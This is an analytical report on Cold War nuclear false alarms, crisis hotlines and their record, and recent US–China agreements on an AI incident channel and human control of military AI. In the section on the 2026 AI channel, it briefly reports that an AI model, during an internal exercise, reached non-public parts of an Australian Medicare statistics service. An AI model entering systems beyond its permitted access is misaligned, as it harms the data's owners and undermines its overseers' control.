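On 3 October 1979, a falling rocket body appeared on radar to be a missile launched from a submarine. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, took the call at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he told the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

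Five weeks later, on 9 November, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live displays at NORAD, the US–Canadian warning command. Screens showed 1,400 incoming missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Bomber crews boarded their planes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that it took six minutes to establish that satellite data did not confirm an attack. Officers also called the radar sites, which reported no missiles. Some people had doubted the warning from the beginning because relations with Moscow were relatively calm.

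Brzezinski came close to waking President Carter over one of these alarms. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom called Brzezinski to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the US had to hit back, but he waited for confirmation. A minute before he meant to call Carter, Odom rang a third time to say that other systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates blamed an exercise tape, which fits November better.

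### The night of 3 June 1980

The June alarm has the most detailed minute-by-minute record. At about 2:26 a.m., a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines, because his instructions required this at any indication of attack. The screen cleared, then showed missiles launched from the Soviet Union. Then the Pentagon's command post received a warning about submarines.

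Within minutes, all the command posts had decided that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of an attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. The cause was a faulty chip in equipment that constantly sent test messages. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. NORAD had no display showing what it was sending to everyone else.

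The Pentagon's duty officer called a senior conference mainly to make sure everyone knew that nothing was happening. But the conference automatically prompted Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff, and the plane took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat.

Afterwards, the Air Force changed the controller's instructions. Under most conditions, he now had to compare NORAD's warning with data straight from the sensors before alerting the crews. The Air Force had decided that checking a second source was worth a short delay, even when the bombers' survival was at stake.

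Hart and Goldwater concluded that the US had in no way come close to nuclear war, since trained people had judged the data correctly at every step. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, was less reassured. The same false alarm during a political crisis, or on the same night as a real Soviet missile test, might have led more nervous officers to escalate further. A Soviet test did trigger one of the four senior conferences in March 1980, when a submarine exercise launched four missiles. The projected path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, Odom (1980) wrote in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*.

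The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a much worse time, three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a new satellite system reported five missiles from the US, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. He judged it a false alarm. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* recounts his later explanation that an American first strike would have involved a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. He waited some twenty minutes to learn whether he was right.

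### Did anyone call the other side?

None of these accounts describes anyone contacting the adversary during an alarm, although the Washington–Moscow hotline already existed and a 1976 agreement covered urgent nuclear messages. This is understandable, because a reply would probably have taken longer than the five minutes left, and an attacker would have denied the attack anyway.

Five days after the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a private message calling it "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially disturbed by press reports that nobody had told senior US leaders at the time. The White House and the Pentagon replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", wording that a State Department adviser, Marshall Shulman, thought gratuitously insulting. Moscow called the reply unsatisfactory. The two governments did not use the episode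 to agree on how to warn each other next time.

Each alarm involved only one side's machines, so the alarms provide little direct evidence about a flash war. The closest they came to one was through the alerts they triggered, because the other side could in principle detect bombers starting their engines. In 1980 reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might respond to an American alert and set off a chain reaction. An official would not rule it out, and said of the Soviets, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

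The officers handling these alarms had two advantages that an officer using targeting software may lack. Most of the immediate responses, such as starting engines, could be reversed, whereas a missile strike on a radar station cannot. The officers also expected false alarms, because they had dealt with nearly two possible threats a week. Shulman complained of complacency, but this habit of doubt was useful, and research on automation bias suggests that more reliable software would tend to weaken it.

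The warning officers also faced an easier question than Blue's officer did. They needed to know whether any missiles were in the air, and they could check that with a second sensor within minutes. Blue's officer could not have used a sensor to find out why the boat had turned.

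## Which crisis hotlines exist, and have they worked?

Washington and Moscow built their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, when letters between their leaders took hours to arrive. On 26 October 1962, with Soviet missiles in Cuba and US warships around the island, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy suggesting a way out. Staff at the US embassy in Moscow had to translate the letter, encipher it and send it in sections, so Washington did not have the full text for nearly twelve hours. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled handing his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle.

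The next morning, before Kennedy had replied, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter with tougher terms. The same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a US spy plane without permission from Moscow, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess whether Khrushchev had ordered it. When Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles, he had his answer read out on the radio because a cable would have been too slow.

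### The link between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union opened a direct link on 30 August 1963. Teleprinters in the Pentagon and in Moscow exchanged encrypted text, and the link was never the red telephone of popular belief. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages every hour. Freeman and McFarland note in *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026) that the governments chose text to give leaders time to read a message carefully before they responded.

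The hotline between Washington and Moscow was first put to serious use in June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. *Hotline Diplomacy is No Cold War Relic*, a commentary in The National Interest, describes Soviet assurances that Moscow was seeking a diplomatic solution, and American explanations of what the US Sixth Fleet was doing in the Mediterranean. The best example of its use is from 8 June, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, in what Israel called a mistake. US carriers sent planes towards the ship, and so towards a war that Moscow's allies were losing. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over the hotline that the planes were going only to investigate. Kosygin replied the same day that he had passed this on to Egypt.

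Soviet sensors could track the planes but could not have shown why they were flying. The hotline gave Moscow the reason while it still mattered. On 10 June Kosygin also used the hotline to warn of military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Israel accepted a ceasefire that day.

The Americans were not very well prepared for the first message. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, recalled that the line ended in the Pentagon and that he had to have it extended to the White House. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, who was in Washington advising Johnson during the war, recalled that the US operators had asked their Soviet counterparts how to address Kosygin, and so addressed the president's first message to "Comrade Kosygin". He said some Soviet officials wondered if Johnson was making fun of them.

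It is hard to say how much the link changed in 1967. Neither leader wanted a war with the other, and both had ambassadors who could have carried the same assurances a few hours later. That delay would probably have made little difference for most of the messages, but it would have mattered for the planes heading towards the Liberty.

The hotline was less important in the next Arab–Israeli war, in October 1973. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and President Nixon used it to exchange messages about Israeli breaches of a ceasefire, but the most dangerous message came by telephone on the night of 24 October, when Dobrynin called Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, with a letter in which Brezhnev threatened to act in the region without the Americans. Kissinger and other officials raised the alert level of US forces around the world while Nixon slept. Soviet leaders had to work out for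 themselves what the alert meant. According to Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended their meetings, they decided to ignore it. Brezhnev's restraint did more than the hotline to prevent escalation that night.

Freeman and McFarland write that the two governments later used the link dozens of times. They quote Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, who called it "invaluable in major crises" in 1983. Nobody can point to a war that it prevented, but that is a high standard for any communication link.

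### Promising to report accidents

In September 1971 the US and the Soviet Union signed an agreement that is the closest Cold War precedent for an AI incident channel. Each government promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, of unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, and of signs of interference with those systems. They also agreed to give advance notice of missile launches that would leave their own territory in the other's direction. Urgent notices were to go over the hotline.

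The duty to report an incident or a strange radar track applied only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and the government that would have to report it decided whether it could. After the false alarm of November 1979, the Pentagon could therefore maintain that there had been no such risk and nothing to report, while Brezhnev saw a great deal of risk. Any incident channel has this problem, because the government that knows most about an accident also has the most reason to think it too minor to report.

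In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose duty officers exchange standard notices about missile launches and similar events at any hour. Their work is mostly routine, but it mattered on 21 November 2024, when Russia fired the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin's spokesman said Russia's centre had sent Washington an automatic warning 30 minutes before the launch, and the Pentagon confirmed receiving a brief notice. The warning may have changed little, since American satellites would probably have shown where the missile was heading anyway. But it arrived during a war in which the US was arming Ukraine, and no minister had to approve its wording.

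### Washington's calls to Beijing

Freeman and McFarland list several channels between the US and China. The presidents have had a phone link since 1998. The defence ministries agreed on the Defense Telephone Link in February 2008 and added video in 2015. Two memoranda from 2014 cover notice of major military activities and behaviour in encounters at sea and in the air. A hotline for cybercrime followed in 2016. These channels have a poor record in crises. The table follows Freeman and McFarland except for the 2009 case, which comes from a February 2023 Associated Press story in Fortune, *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*.

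| Year | What happened | How Washington tried to make contact | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Clinton called Jiang Zemin, China's leader | No answer for several days |
| 2001 | A US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided | The US ambassador called the foreign ministry | An answer after 12 hours |
| 2009 | Chinese ships surrounded a US surveillance ship | The Pentagon telephoned | The phone rang unanswered; officials talked about 24 hours later |
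| 2016 | A Chinese ship seized a US underwater drone | The US crew used ship-to-ship radio | The Chinese ship acknowledged the messages, then ignored them |
| 2020 | Chinese leaders feared a US attack before the presidential election | The top US general used the defence link | His counterpart took the call, and he reassured him |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan | The defence secretary and the top general sought calls | They could not reach their counterparts |
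| 2023 | A US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon | The defence secretary used the defence link | China's defence minister refused the call |

Accounts of some of these cases conflict. For 2001, a commentary in The National Interest says China snubbed twelve calls from the Bush administration, while Freeman and McFarland describe a twelve-hour wait. One figure may be a garbled version of the other. For 2023, the same commentary describes phones ringing in empty rooms while the balloon was still over the US. The AP reports that Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, called within hours of the shootdown and that his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, declined to come to the phone. The AP's version is better supported, because China's defence ministry confirmed the refusal, saying the US had not created "the proper atmosphere".

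The seven cases in the table also do not all test the same hotline. The Defense Telephone Link did not exist in 1999 or 2001, and nobody seems to have tried it in 2016. Only the 2020 and 2023 calls clearly went over it, though the 2009 call probably did too.

Even when the link works as designed, it is slow. The AP explains that one capital sends the other a request for a call or video conference between senior officials on encrypted lines. The agreement gives the other side 48 hours or more to respond, although the officials can talk immediately. In the example where Blue put the chance of an attack at 50%, waiting was better for Blue only if the window for the attack was at least one and a half times as long as the reply time. That means a window of at least 18 hours for a 12-hour reply, or three days for a 48-hour reply.

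The equipment seems to work. David Sedney, a former Pentagon official who negotiated the 2008 agreement, told the AP that Chinese staff picked up when Americans made test calls or called with holiday greetings. When the subject was more sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders, and "nothing would happen". Chinese officials tend to see the hotline as a way for Washington to talk itself out of trouble it caused.

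None of the unanswered calls led to a war, but in every case the damage was done before anyone picked up a phone. When the ambassador called in 2001, the American plane was already on a Chinese runway and the Chinese pilot was missing. China released the 24 crew members after eleven days, and the twelve-hour wait for a first answer made little difference to the outcome. The balloon was already in the sea when Austin called. Both governments had time in these crises because neither side was waiting to fire again. That makes them weak evidence about a crisis like the one in the strait, where there was another exchange every six minutes.

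In 2020, China did not have to ask for reassurance. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart to say that President Trump was not about to manufacture a crisis with China. Milley had learned of China's fear partly through "Track 2" contacts, unofficial meetings between people such as retired officers, who had passed the concern on to the Pentagon. The hotline and the retired officers therefore share the credit. It is also unclear how much danger there was, since a Chinese government that feared an attack was not necessarily close to launching one.

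### Phones between commanders in Syria

A hotline between local headquarters can be much faster than one between ministries. From October 2015, US officers at an air base in Qatar and Russian officers at an air base in Syria spoke regularly by phone to keep their aircraft out of each other's way. On 17 September 2016, they had to use that line to stop an attack already under way.

The US-led coalition mistook Syrian government soldiers near the city of Deir ez-Zor for Islamic State fighters and killed dozens of them in airstrikes. A Russian officer called the hotline to report the mistake, but his usual American contact was not there, and he waited for him instead of telling the officer who had answered. According to the US military's investigation, the delay lasted 27 minutes, during which the coalition made 15 of its 37 strikes. It ended the attack within minutes of getting the message.

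This is the clearest case of a hotline stopping an attack, but it also shows how slow even a working line between two operations rooms can be. The caller had the facts and the person who answered could have passed them on, but habit delayed the message by 27 minutes, which would have been long enough for four exchanges of fire in the strait. The two headquarters could easily have avoided the delay by agreeing beforehand that any duty officer could take a message.

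The US also once received wrong information over the line. On 7 February 2018 several hundred pro-government fighters, many of them Russian mercenaries, attacked a position in eastern Syria where US special forces were working with local allies. American officers phoned the Russians before and during the attack. Jim Mattis, then defence secretary, later told the Senate that the Russian command had assured the US the attackers were not its people, and that he then ordered the force "annihilated". American strikes killed many of the attackers, by some estimates more than a hundred.

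The Russian officers may have meant that the attackers were not soldiers, may not have known who they were, or may have lied. The call probably helped keep the two militaries from fighting each other directly, which was the line's purpose. But it also removed the main American reason for holding back, so the false answer may have led to more Russian deaths than an unanswered call would have.

Russia also protested US military action in Syria by announcing that it was suspending the line. In April 2017, the US used the line to warn Russia before firing cruise missiles at a Syrian air base, and no Russians are known to have died. Russia then announced the suspension. It made a similar announcement that June, after a US jet shot down a Syrian one. Both times the two militaries were soon talking again, presumably because Russian pilots needed the line as much as American pilots did.

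### India and Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile carried no live warhead and came down near the town of Mian Channu about seven minutes later, hurting nobody. Pakistan's military disclosed the event on 10 March, and India publicly admitted it on 11 March, blaming a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. The two countries' armies have had a hotline for decades, and India had good reason to use it at once, but Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately.

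Bloomberg later reported, from unnamed sources, that Pakistan had prepared to strike back with a similar missile but held off because its initial assessment suggested that something was wrong with the launch. If so, Pakistani officers reached the right conclusion without Indian help. The incident is the closest real counterpart to Red's faulty boat, and it shows how little a hotline guarantees. India's line to Pakistan was open throughout, but before using it, the people who knew about the mistake had to find out how it had happened and decide who would take the blame. India eventually dismissed three air force officers.

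The same line had a more direct effect in May 2025. Early on 7 May, India struck sites in Pakistan in response to an attack that killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, India's director general of military operations, said he contacted his Pakistani counterpart soon afterwards to explain the strikes. By his account, Pakistan turned him away and promised a severe response. The two countries then attacked each other with drones, missiles and artillery for more than three days.

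At 15:35 Indian time on 10 May, the Pakistani director called Ghai, and they agreed that all firing would stop at 17:00. The two generals had the authority to give orders, and they had arranged for nuclear powers to stop firing within 85 minutes of the call. Each side accused the other of violations within hours, but the truce held.

The hotline gave both armies a time to stop and a way to confirm it, which a statement from a third country could not have done as well. It is much harder to credit the hotline with the decision to stop, since the same two offices had been in contact on 7 May and achieved nothing. On the morning of the ceasefire, India had hit several Pakistani air bases and Pakistan had struck back, so each government could tell its public that it had won. American officials had also been phoning both capitals. President Trump, who announced the ceasefire before either government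 did, said the US had mediated it, while India says the two militaries settled it between themselves. Both accounts can be partly right, because the calls from Washington may explain why the Pakistani general called his Indian counterpart.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed since 2024

On 16 November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Lonergan (2026) recounts in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. The agreement did not define control or provide for inspections. Three days later, Robertson's *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (2024) reported that the defence ministers' talks had broken down for the first time in a year, despite the leaders' agreement.

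In November 2025, after meeting China's defence minister, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the two countries would set up military channels "to deconflict and de-escalate". Freeman and McFarland called this a ritual that was unlikely to have any practical effect.

The governments went further in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington and they announced two separate measures for emergency communication. The White House described the first as a channel for incidents involving "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and attached it to a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The second is a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication between the two militaries, which they agreed to sign "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). An AP report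 published by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), also lists the two separately.

| | AI incident channel | Military memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Serious incidents involving advanced AI models | Preventing and handling crises between the armed forces |
| Officials in the related talks | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng | A Pentagon director for China policy and a senior colonel from the Chinese military's foreign affairs office |
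| Who would answer an alert | Not public | Not public |
| Position in early December 2026 | No public sign that the November session of the dialogue took place | No public sign of a signature |

As officials have described it, the AI channel is about what models do and has little to do with strikes. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two governments would use the dialogue to share ways of testing advanced models, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) mentions an incident that could well count as serious if it happened between rivals. In June, during an internal exercise at OpenAI, one of the company's models got into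 non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. The government of Australia, an American ally, was not told until September, according to Information Age.

Red's boat would probably fall outside such a channel, since a navigation fault in a patrol boat is not an incident with an advanced model, and would go through the military channel instead. A drone swarm controlled by a frontier model might belong in either channel, and in a real crisis officials could lose time deciding which one to use.

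The governments have left most of the details open. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is not clear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side might mistake a technical failure for an attack. There is also political resistance, with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, saying that the dialogue must not drift towards global governance of the technology.

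The military track has at least produced meetings. US and Chinese officials held the fourth session of their working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that they discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. China's defence ministry confirmed the session ten days later, in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that naval officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November for their regular talks on safety at sea and reviewed how the rules for encounters had worked during the year.

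Progress on the memorandum seems slow. Tserkovny (2026), in the Russian magazine *Profile*, relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the US administration were holding it up, and that negotiators hoped to finish before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. That is thin evidence for the cause of the delay, but the Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither a signed memorandum nor a session of the AI dialogue. It mentions an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship and Xi's call to keep AI under human control. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

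### The Shenzhen pledge

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced a more specific result. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he says the presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then says that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without human involvement.

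If the pledge covers any military decision, it would rule out a ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles, which neither navy is likely to give up. If it covers only major operations, a single shot at a boat may not count, even though the crisis in the strait began with one. The word "involved" is also weak, because both navies would have kept either version of the pledge. An officer on the Blue frigate approved both strikes, and Red's officer approved the reply.

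The pledge could still be useful if both governments wrote down what it means and told their forces to follow it, but they had not done so by the end of November. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work, and the Chinese account of the meeting includes only Xi's general remark about human control.

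### Successes that leave no trace

The public record probably makes hotlines look worse than they are. When China refused Austin's call in 2023, the Pentagon told reporters within days. The public learned of Milley's successful 2020 call almost a year later, and only because two journalists, Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, described it in a book. If calls settled six of ten crises, but the public learned of only one success and all four failures, hotlines would appear to work one time in five.

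Unreported successes can't explain the whole poor record of the US–China link. Sedney worked on the Pentagon's side of it and would have known about quiet successes in its early years, and he says substantive calls went nowhere. The later years are harder to judge, because a Chinese general who takes an American call and settles a small dispute at sea has no reason to publicize it.

Hotlines can also look more effective than they are, because leaders answer the phone when they already want a way out, and the crisis might have ended anyway. The May 2025 ceasefire and most of the 1967 messages may be examples.

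Allowing for both biases, the better cases are Johnson's message about the planes, Milley's call and the Oreshnik notice. Each told a nervous rival what was or was not about to happen, and each was useful even without a reply. The time a ministry takes to agree on an answer, which caused so much trouble in the strait, therefore hardly mattered. In the weakest cases, one side asked an angry government for an explanation or a meeting that it had no wish to give.

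The sender can give this kind of warning only if it knows in advance what its own forces will do. India could not have warned Pakistan about a missile it launched by accident, and Red's ministry first heard about the faulty boat at 02:40, 24 minutes after both navies had fired.

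## Why do militaries resist hotlines?

Some governments stay silent even when they know what has happened, as China's defence minister did when he declined the American call about the balloon in 2023.

Other governments have made similar choices, either refusing to build a channel or refusing to answer an existing one. Stokes and Cooper (2020) write in *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms* that Beijing has resisted crisis rules for coast guards and for its maritime militia, the fishing fleets that back up its territorial claims. Russia's defence minister and top general refused calls from their American counterparts for more than two months after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

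A military can also use a hotline without letting it delay an operation. On 17 September 2018, Israeli jets struck targets in Syria, and a Syrian missile fired in response hit a Russian plane, killing all 15 people aboard. Russia said Israel had warned it over their hotline less than a minute before the strike. Israel said it had given more notice.

Militaries decline to build or answer hotlines for reasons that are mostly political and older than AI. Of these reasons, faster targeting matters most for their refusal to be slowed down.

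### Seatbelts for speeders

Chinese officials say openly that hotlines make it safer for the US to operate near China's coast, and Beijing wants those operations to stop. Freeman and McFarland call this the "seatbelts for speeders" argument. *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore* (Haenle, 2021) reports that a defence ministry spokesman, Tan Kefei, objected in 2021 to American talk of a new hotline at a time when the US was building up its forces in the region.

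Chinese scholars who favour better hotlines say much the same. Zhang Tuosheng (2025), in *An Opportunity to Strengthen China-U.S. Crisis Management*, rejects the American habit of "first creating a crisis or risk and then demanding crisis management", citing Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Zhang Gaosheng (2025), in *Safety Valve Needed for Crisis Management*, accuses Washington of stressing what happens after a crisis starts because it wants excuses for military provocation. So there is good evidence that Beijing holds this view, at least in public.

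Whether a hotline would harm China by encouraging more US patrols depends on what counts as harm. Suppose US forces fly 1,000 patrols a year near China, one in 1,000 ends in a collision, and one collision in ten leads to fighting. That makes 0.1 expected fights a year. If a hotline halved the chance that a collision leads to fighting, the US would have to double its patrols to bring the number back to 0.1, which seems unlikely. But Beijing objects to the patrols themselves. If the hotline encouraged the US to fly 1,200, the expected number of fights would still be 40% lower than before, and Beijing could reasonably feel worse off.

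There is little sign that withholding the hotline has reduced the patrols, which continued after the 2001 collision and through years of unanswered calls. But outsiders can't know how many flights American commanders cancelled out of caution, so withholding it could have had some effect.

Some Americans make the same argument about China. Stokes and Cooper draw on Schelling's idea that threats often work because events might get out of control. A channel that makes escalation less likely therefore weakens the threat and may tempt the other side to take more risks. They want the US to agree only to new mechanisms that would restrain Beijing, and suggest that wider agreements with China's neighbours could be a precondition.

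### Silence as leverage

Militaries may resist hotlines because a rival who doesn't know what they will do may be more careful, and because a quick call could give away gains that a crisis might bring. The best documentary evidence for this reasoning is the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the Chinese military's National Defense University. Morris and Marcrum (2022), in *Another “Hotline” with China Isn’t the Answer*, quote its advice to "skillfully handle the relationship between concealed intentions and communicating information". The textbook also recommends shows of strength and, if those fail, a small battle to stop a larger war.

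Morris and Marcrum conclude that Beijing uses hotlines to stall until it has the most leverage. This conclusion goes further than the passages they quote, which discuss controlling information and using force but not stalling. The same passages call for "necessary information transparency".

Chinese scholars come closer to endorsing escalation as a tool. In *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow discuss work by Zhang Tuosheng and by Chen Xiancai of Xiamen University, who both regard the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 as a success. China held exercises and fired missiles into the sea about 56 km from Taiwan's main commercial ports. They believe this taught Washington how sensitive the issue of Taiwan was. Zhang calls the aim "fighting without breaking", meaning pressing hard while avoiding war. Wuthnow doubts that civilian scholars represent the generals' views.

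Some Chinese experts told Haenle in 2021 that military contacts could be counterproductive because they reduce American uncertainty. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* (2026), a manual based on more than 15 years of simulations and dialogues with Chinese participants, also lists this among the arguments made within the Chinese military.

American specialists disagree about how much of China's silence is deliberate. In The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* (2023), Michael Green, who handled Asia policy in George W. Bush's White House, says the Chinese "want us to be anxious and nervous". Victor Cha of CSIS thinks they stay silent because nobody wants to carry bad news to the top, not as a tactic. The 2020 call fits Green's account a little better, because China's leaders were the anxious ones that time and their general answered.

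India has also let a call go unanswered while it had the upper hand. In February 2019 Indian planes bombed a site in Pakistan, and the next day Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot. Ajay Bisaria, then India's envoy to Islamabad, later wrote in a memoir that his Pakistani counterpart rang around midnight to say that Prime Minister Imran Khan wanted to speak to Narendra Modi. Bisaria checked, and replied that Modi was not available. Khan announced the next day that Pakistan would free the pilot. Other governments were also pressing Khan, so it is hard to know how much India's silence contributed to his decision.

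Ignoring a hotline call to put pressure on a rival is risky when the rival can strike first. In the earlier example, Blue did better to strike once it put the chance of a Red attack above 40%. If Red had ignored a call to look unpredictable, and Blue's estimate had risen from 30% to 45%, Blue would have had a reason to strike.

### Who may pick up the phone

An officer may also stay silent because he lacks permission to speak. In *Research on China's Behavior in International Military Security Crises* (2011), Zhang Tuosheng explains that the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group of men who lead the Communist Party, has the final say in a security crisis. Separate party bodies for foreign affairs, Taiwan and the military prepare the policy.

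Foreign observers have mostly inferred the effect on phone calls, but the inference is well supported. Freeman and McFarland write that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington before the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. Lower officials who talked to Washington earlier could be accused of being under foreign influence. The Quincy Institute says that subordinates tend to delay reporting bad news, and that Xi Jinping's purges have made people less willing to take responsibility for anything that looks like a concession.

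Americans have sometimes made this worse by trying to reach the wrong person. In 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried three times to arrange talks with Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of the commission that runs China's armed forces. Chinese media complained that protocol required him to ask for the defence minister, Wei Fenghe, who had less power. Stokes and Cooper describe a similar mismatch between the US National Security Council and China's National Security Commission, which sounds like its counterpart but mostly handles domestic security.

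Freeman and McFarland favour a text line on which a duty officer could acknowledge a message without formally replying, an idea they take from the risk researcher Christian Ruhl. An acknowledgement would have been enough for a message like Johnson's in 1967 about the American planes. It would help Blue's ministry much less at 02:50, when it needs an explanation from Red.

Lack of authority can explain a slow reply better than it can explain a refusal. In 2023 the minister himself declined the call, and his ministry gave a political reason.

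### Weakness and secrecy

Some Chinese scholars argue that the Cold War hotline, which suited two equals, is a poor fit for China. Hu (2022), in *Systemic obstacles and possible solutions to crisis management*, says that the US–Soviet competition is not comparable with today's. Hu Bo, a maritime strategist at Peking University, has also argued that China can't safely be as open as the stronger side. Freeman and McFarland quote Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University as saying that Beijing puts building its ability to retaliate ahead of reassuring others and keeps a high level of secrecy.

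An analysis from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, supports the comparison with the Soviet Union. It notes that Washington and Moscow reached their agreements while relations were improving and their arsenals were roughly equal, and that their ships and planes met all over the world. Each side therefore wanted protection from the other's captains. Chinese and American forces, by contrast, meet mostly near China.

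Haenle's findings, however, suggest that weakness is not the main reason for silence. Chinese generals and scholars put deterrence further ahead of dialogue as they grew more confident that their missiles could destroy American ships. Secrecy is also a weaker reason to refuse phone calls than to refuse arms inspections. Red could admit that a patrol boat had lost its steering without revealing where it keeps its missiles.

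AI may make the weaker side more secretive. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a Tsinghua collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), Qi Haotian warns that better reconnaissance could make a weaker nuclear power fear that it must use its weapons or lose them. A government with that fear has more to hide, but also a greater need for a reliable way to hear that no attack is coming. Qi wants more communication.

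### Settling the quarrel first

Beijing also holds that a hotline leaves the causes of a crisis in place. Chen Xiancai's *Taiwan Strait Crisis and Risk Management* (2018) argues that crisis management has a real effect only if it removes those causes, and that until the Taiwan question is settled it can only ease tensions temporarily. For Beijing, the causes of its crises with Washington include American support for Taiwan and, as Freeman and McFarland put it, a failure to accept the legitimacy of China's political system, neither of which duty officers can settle over a hotline.

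This disagreement affects even routine meetings. Hu (2022) explains in *Current Mechanisms for China-US Maritime Crisis Management* that in the annual talks on safety at sea, China wants to discuss sovereignty as well as how ships are handled, while the US mainly wants to discuss ship handling. He adds that both sides have become less willing to compromise on the agenda. Wuthnow says the talks have tended to turn into presentations about the other side's misconduct.

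The best reply is in Chen's own history. In 1990, several people died when Taiwan sent back migrants who had crossed the strait illegally from the mainland. Neither government recognized the other, so the two Red Cross organizations agreed on a procedure for returning migrants without settling who governed what. Chen counts this as a success, and thinks communication channels matter most while the main dispute is unresolved. American and Chinese diplomats also met regularly for years from the 1950s without official recognition between their governments.

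### Washington's own limits

A 1999 US law bars the Pentagon from contacts with the Chinese military that would create a security risk by exposing any of twelve sensitive subjects, including nuclear operations and surveillance and reconnaissance. The law doesn't ban crisis calls, but an American officer who wanted to tell a Chinese officer how a sensor and software had identified a boat as a target would come very close to those subjects, and would probably want a lawyer's opinion first.

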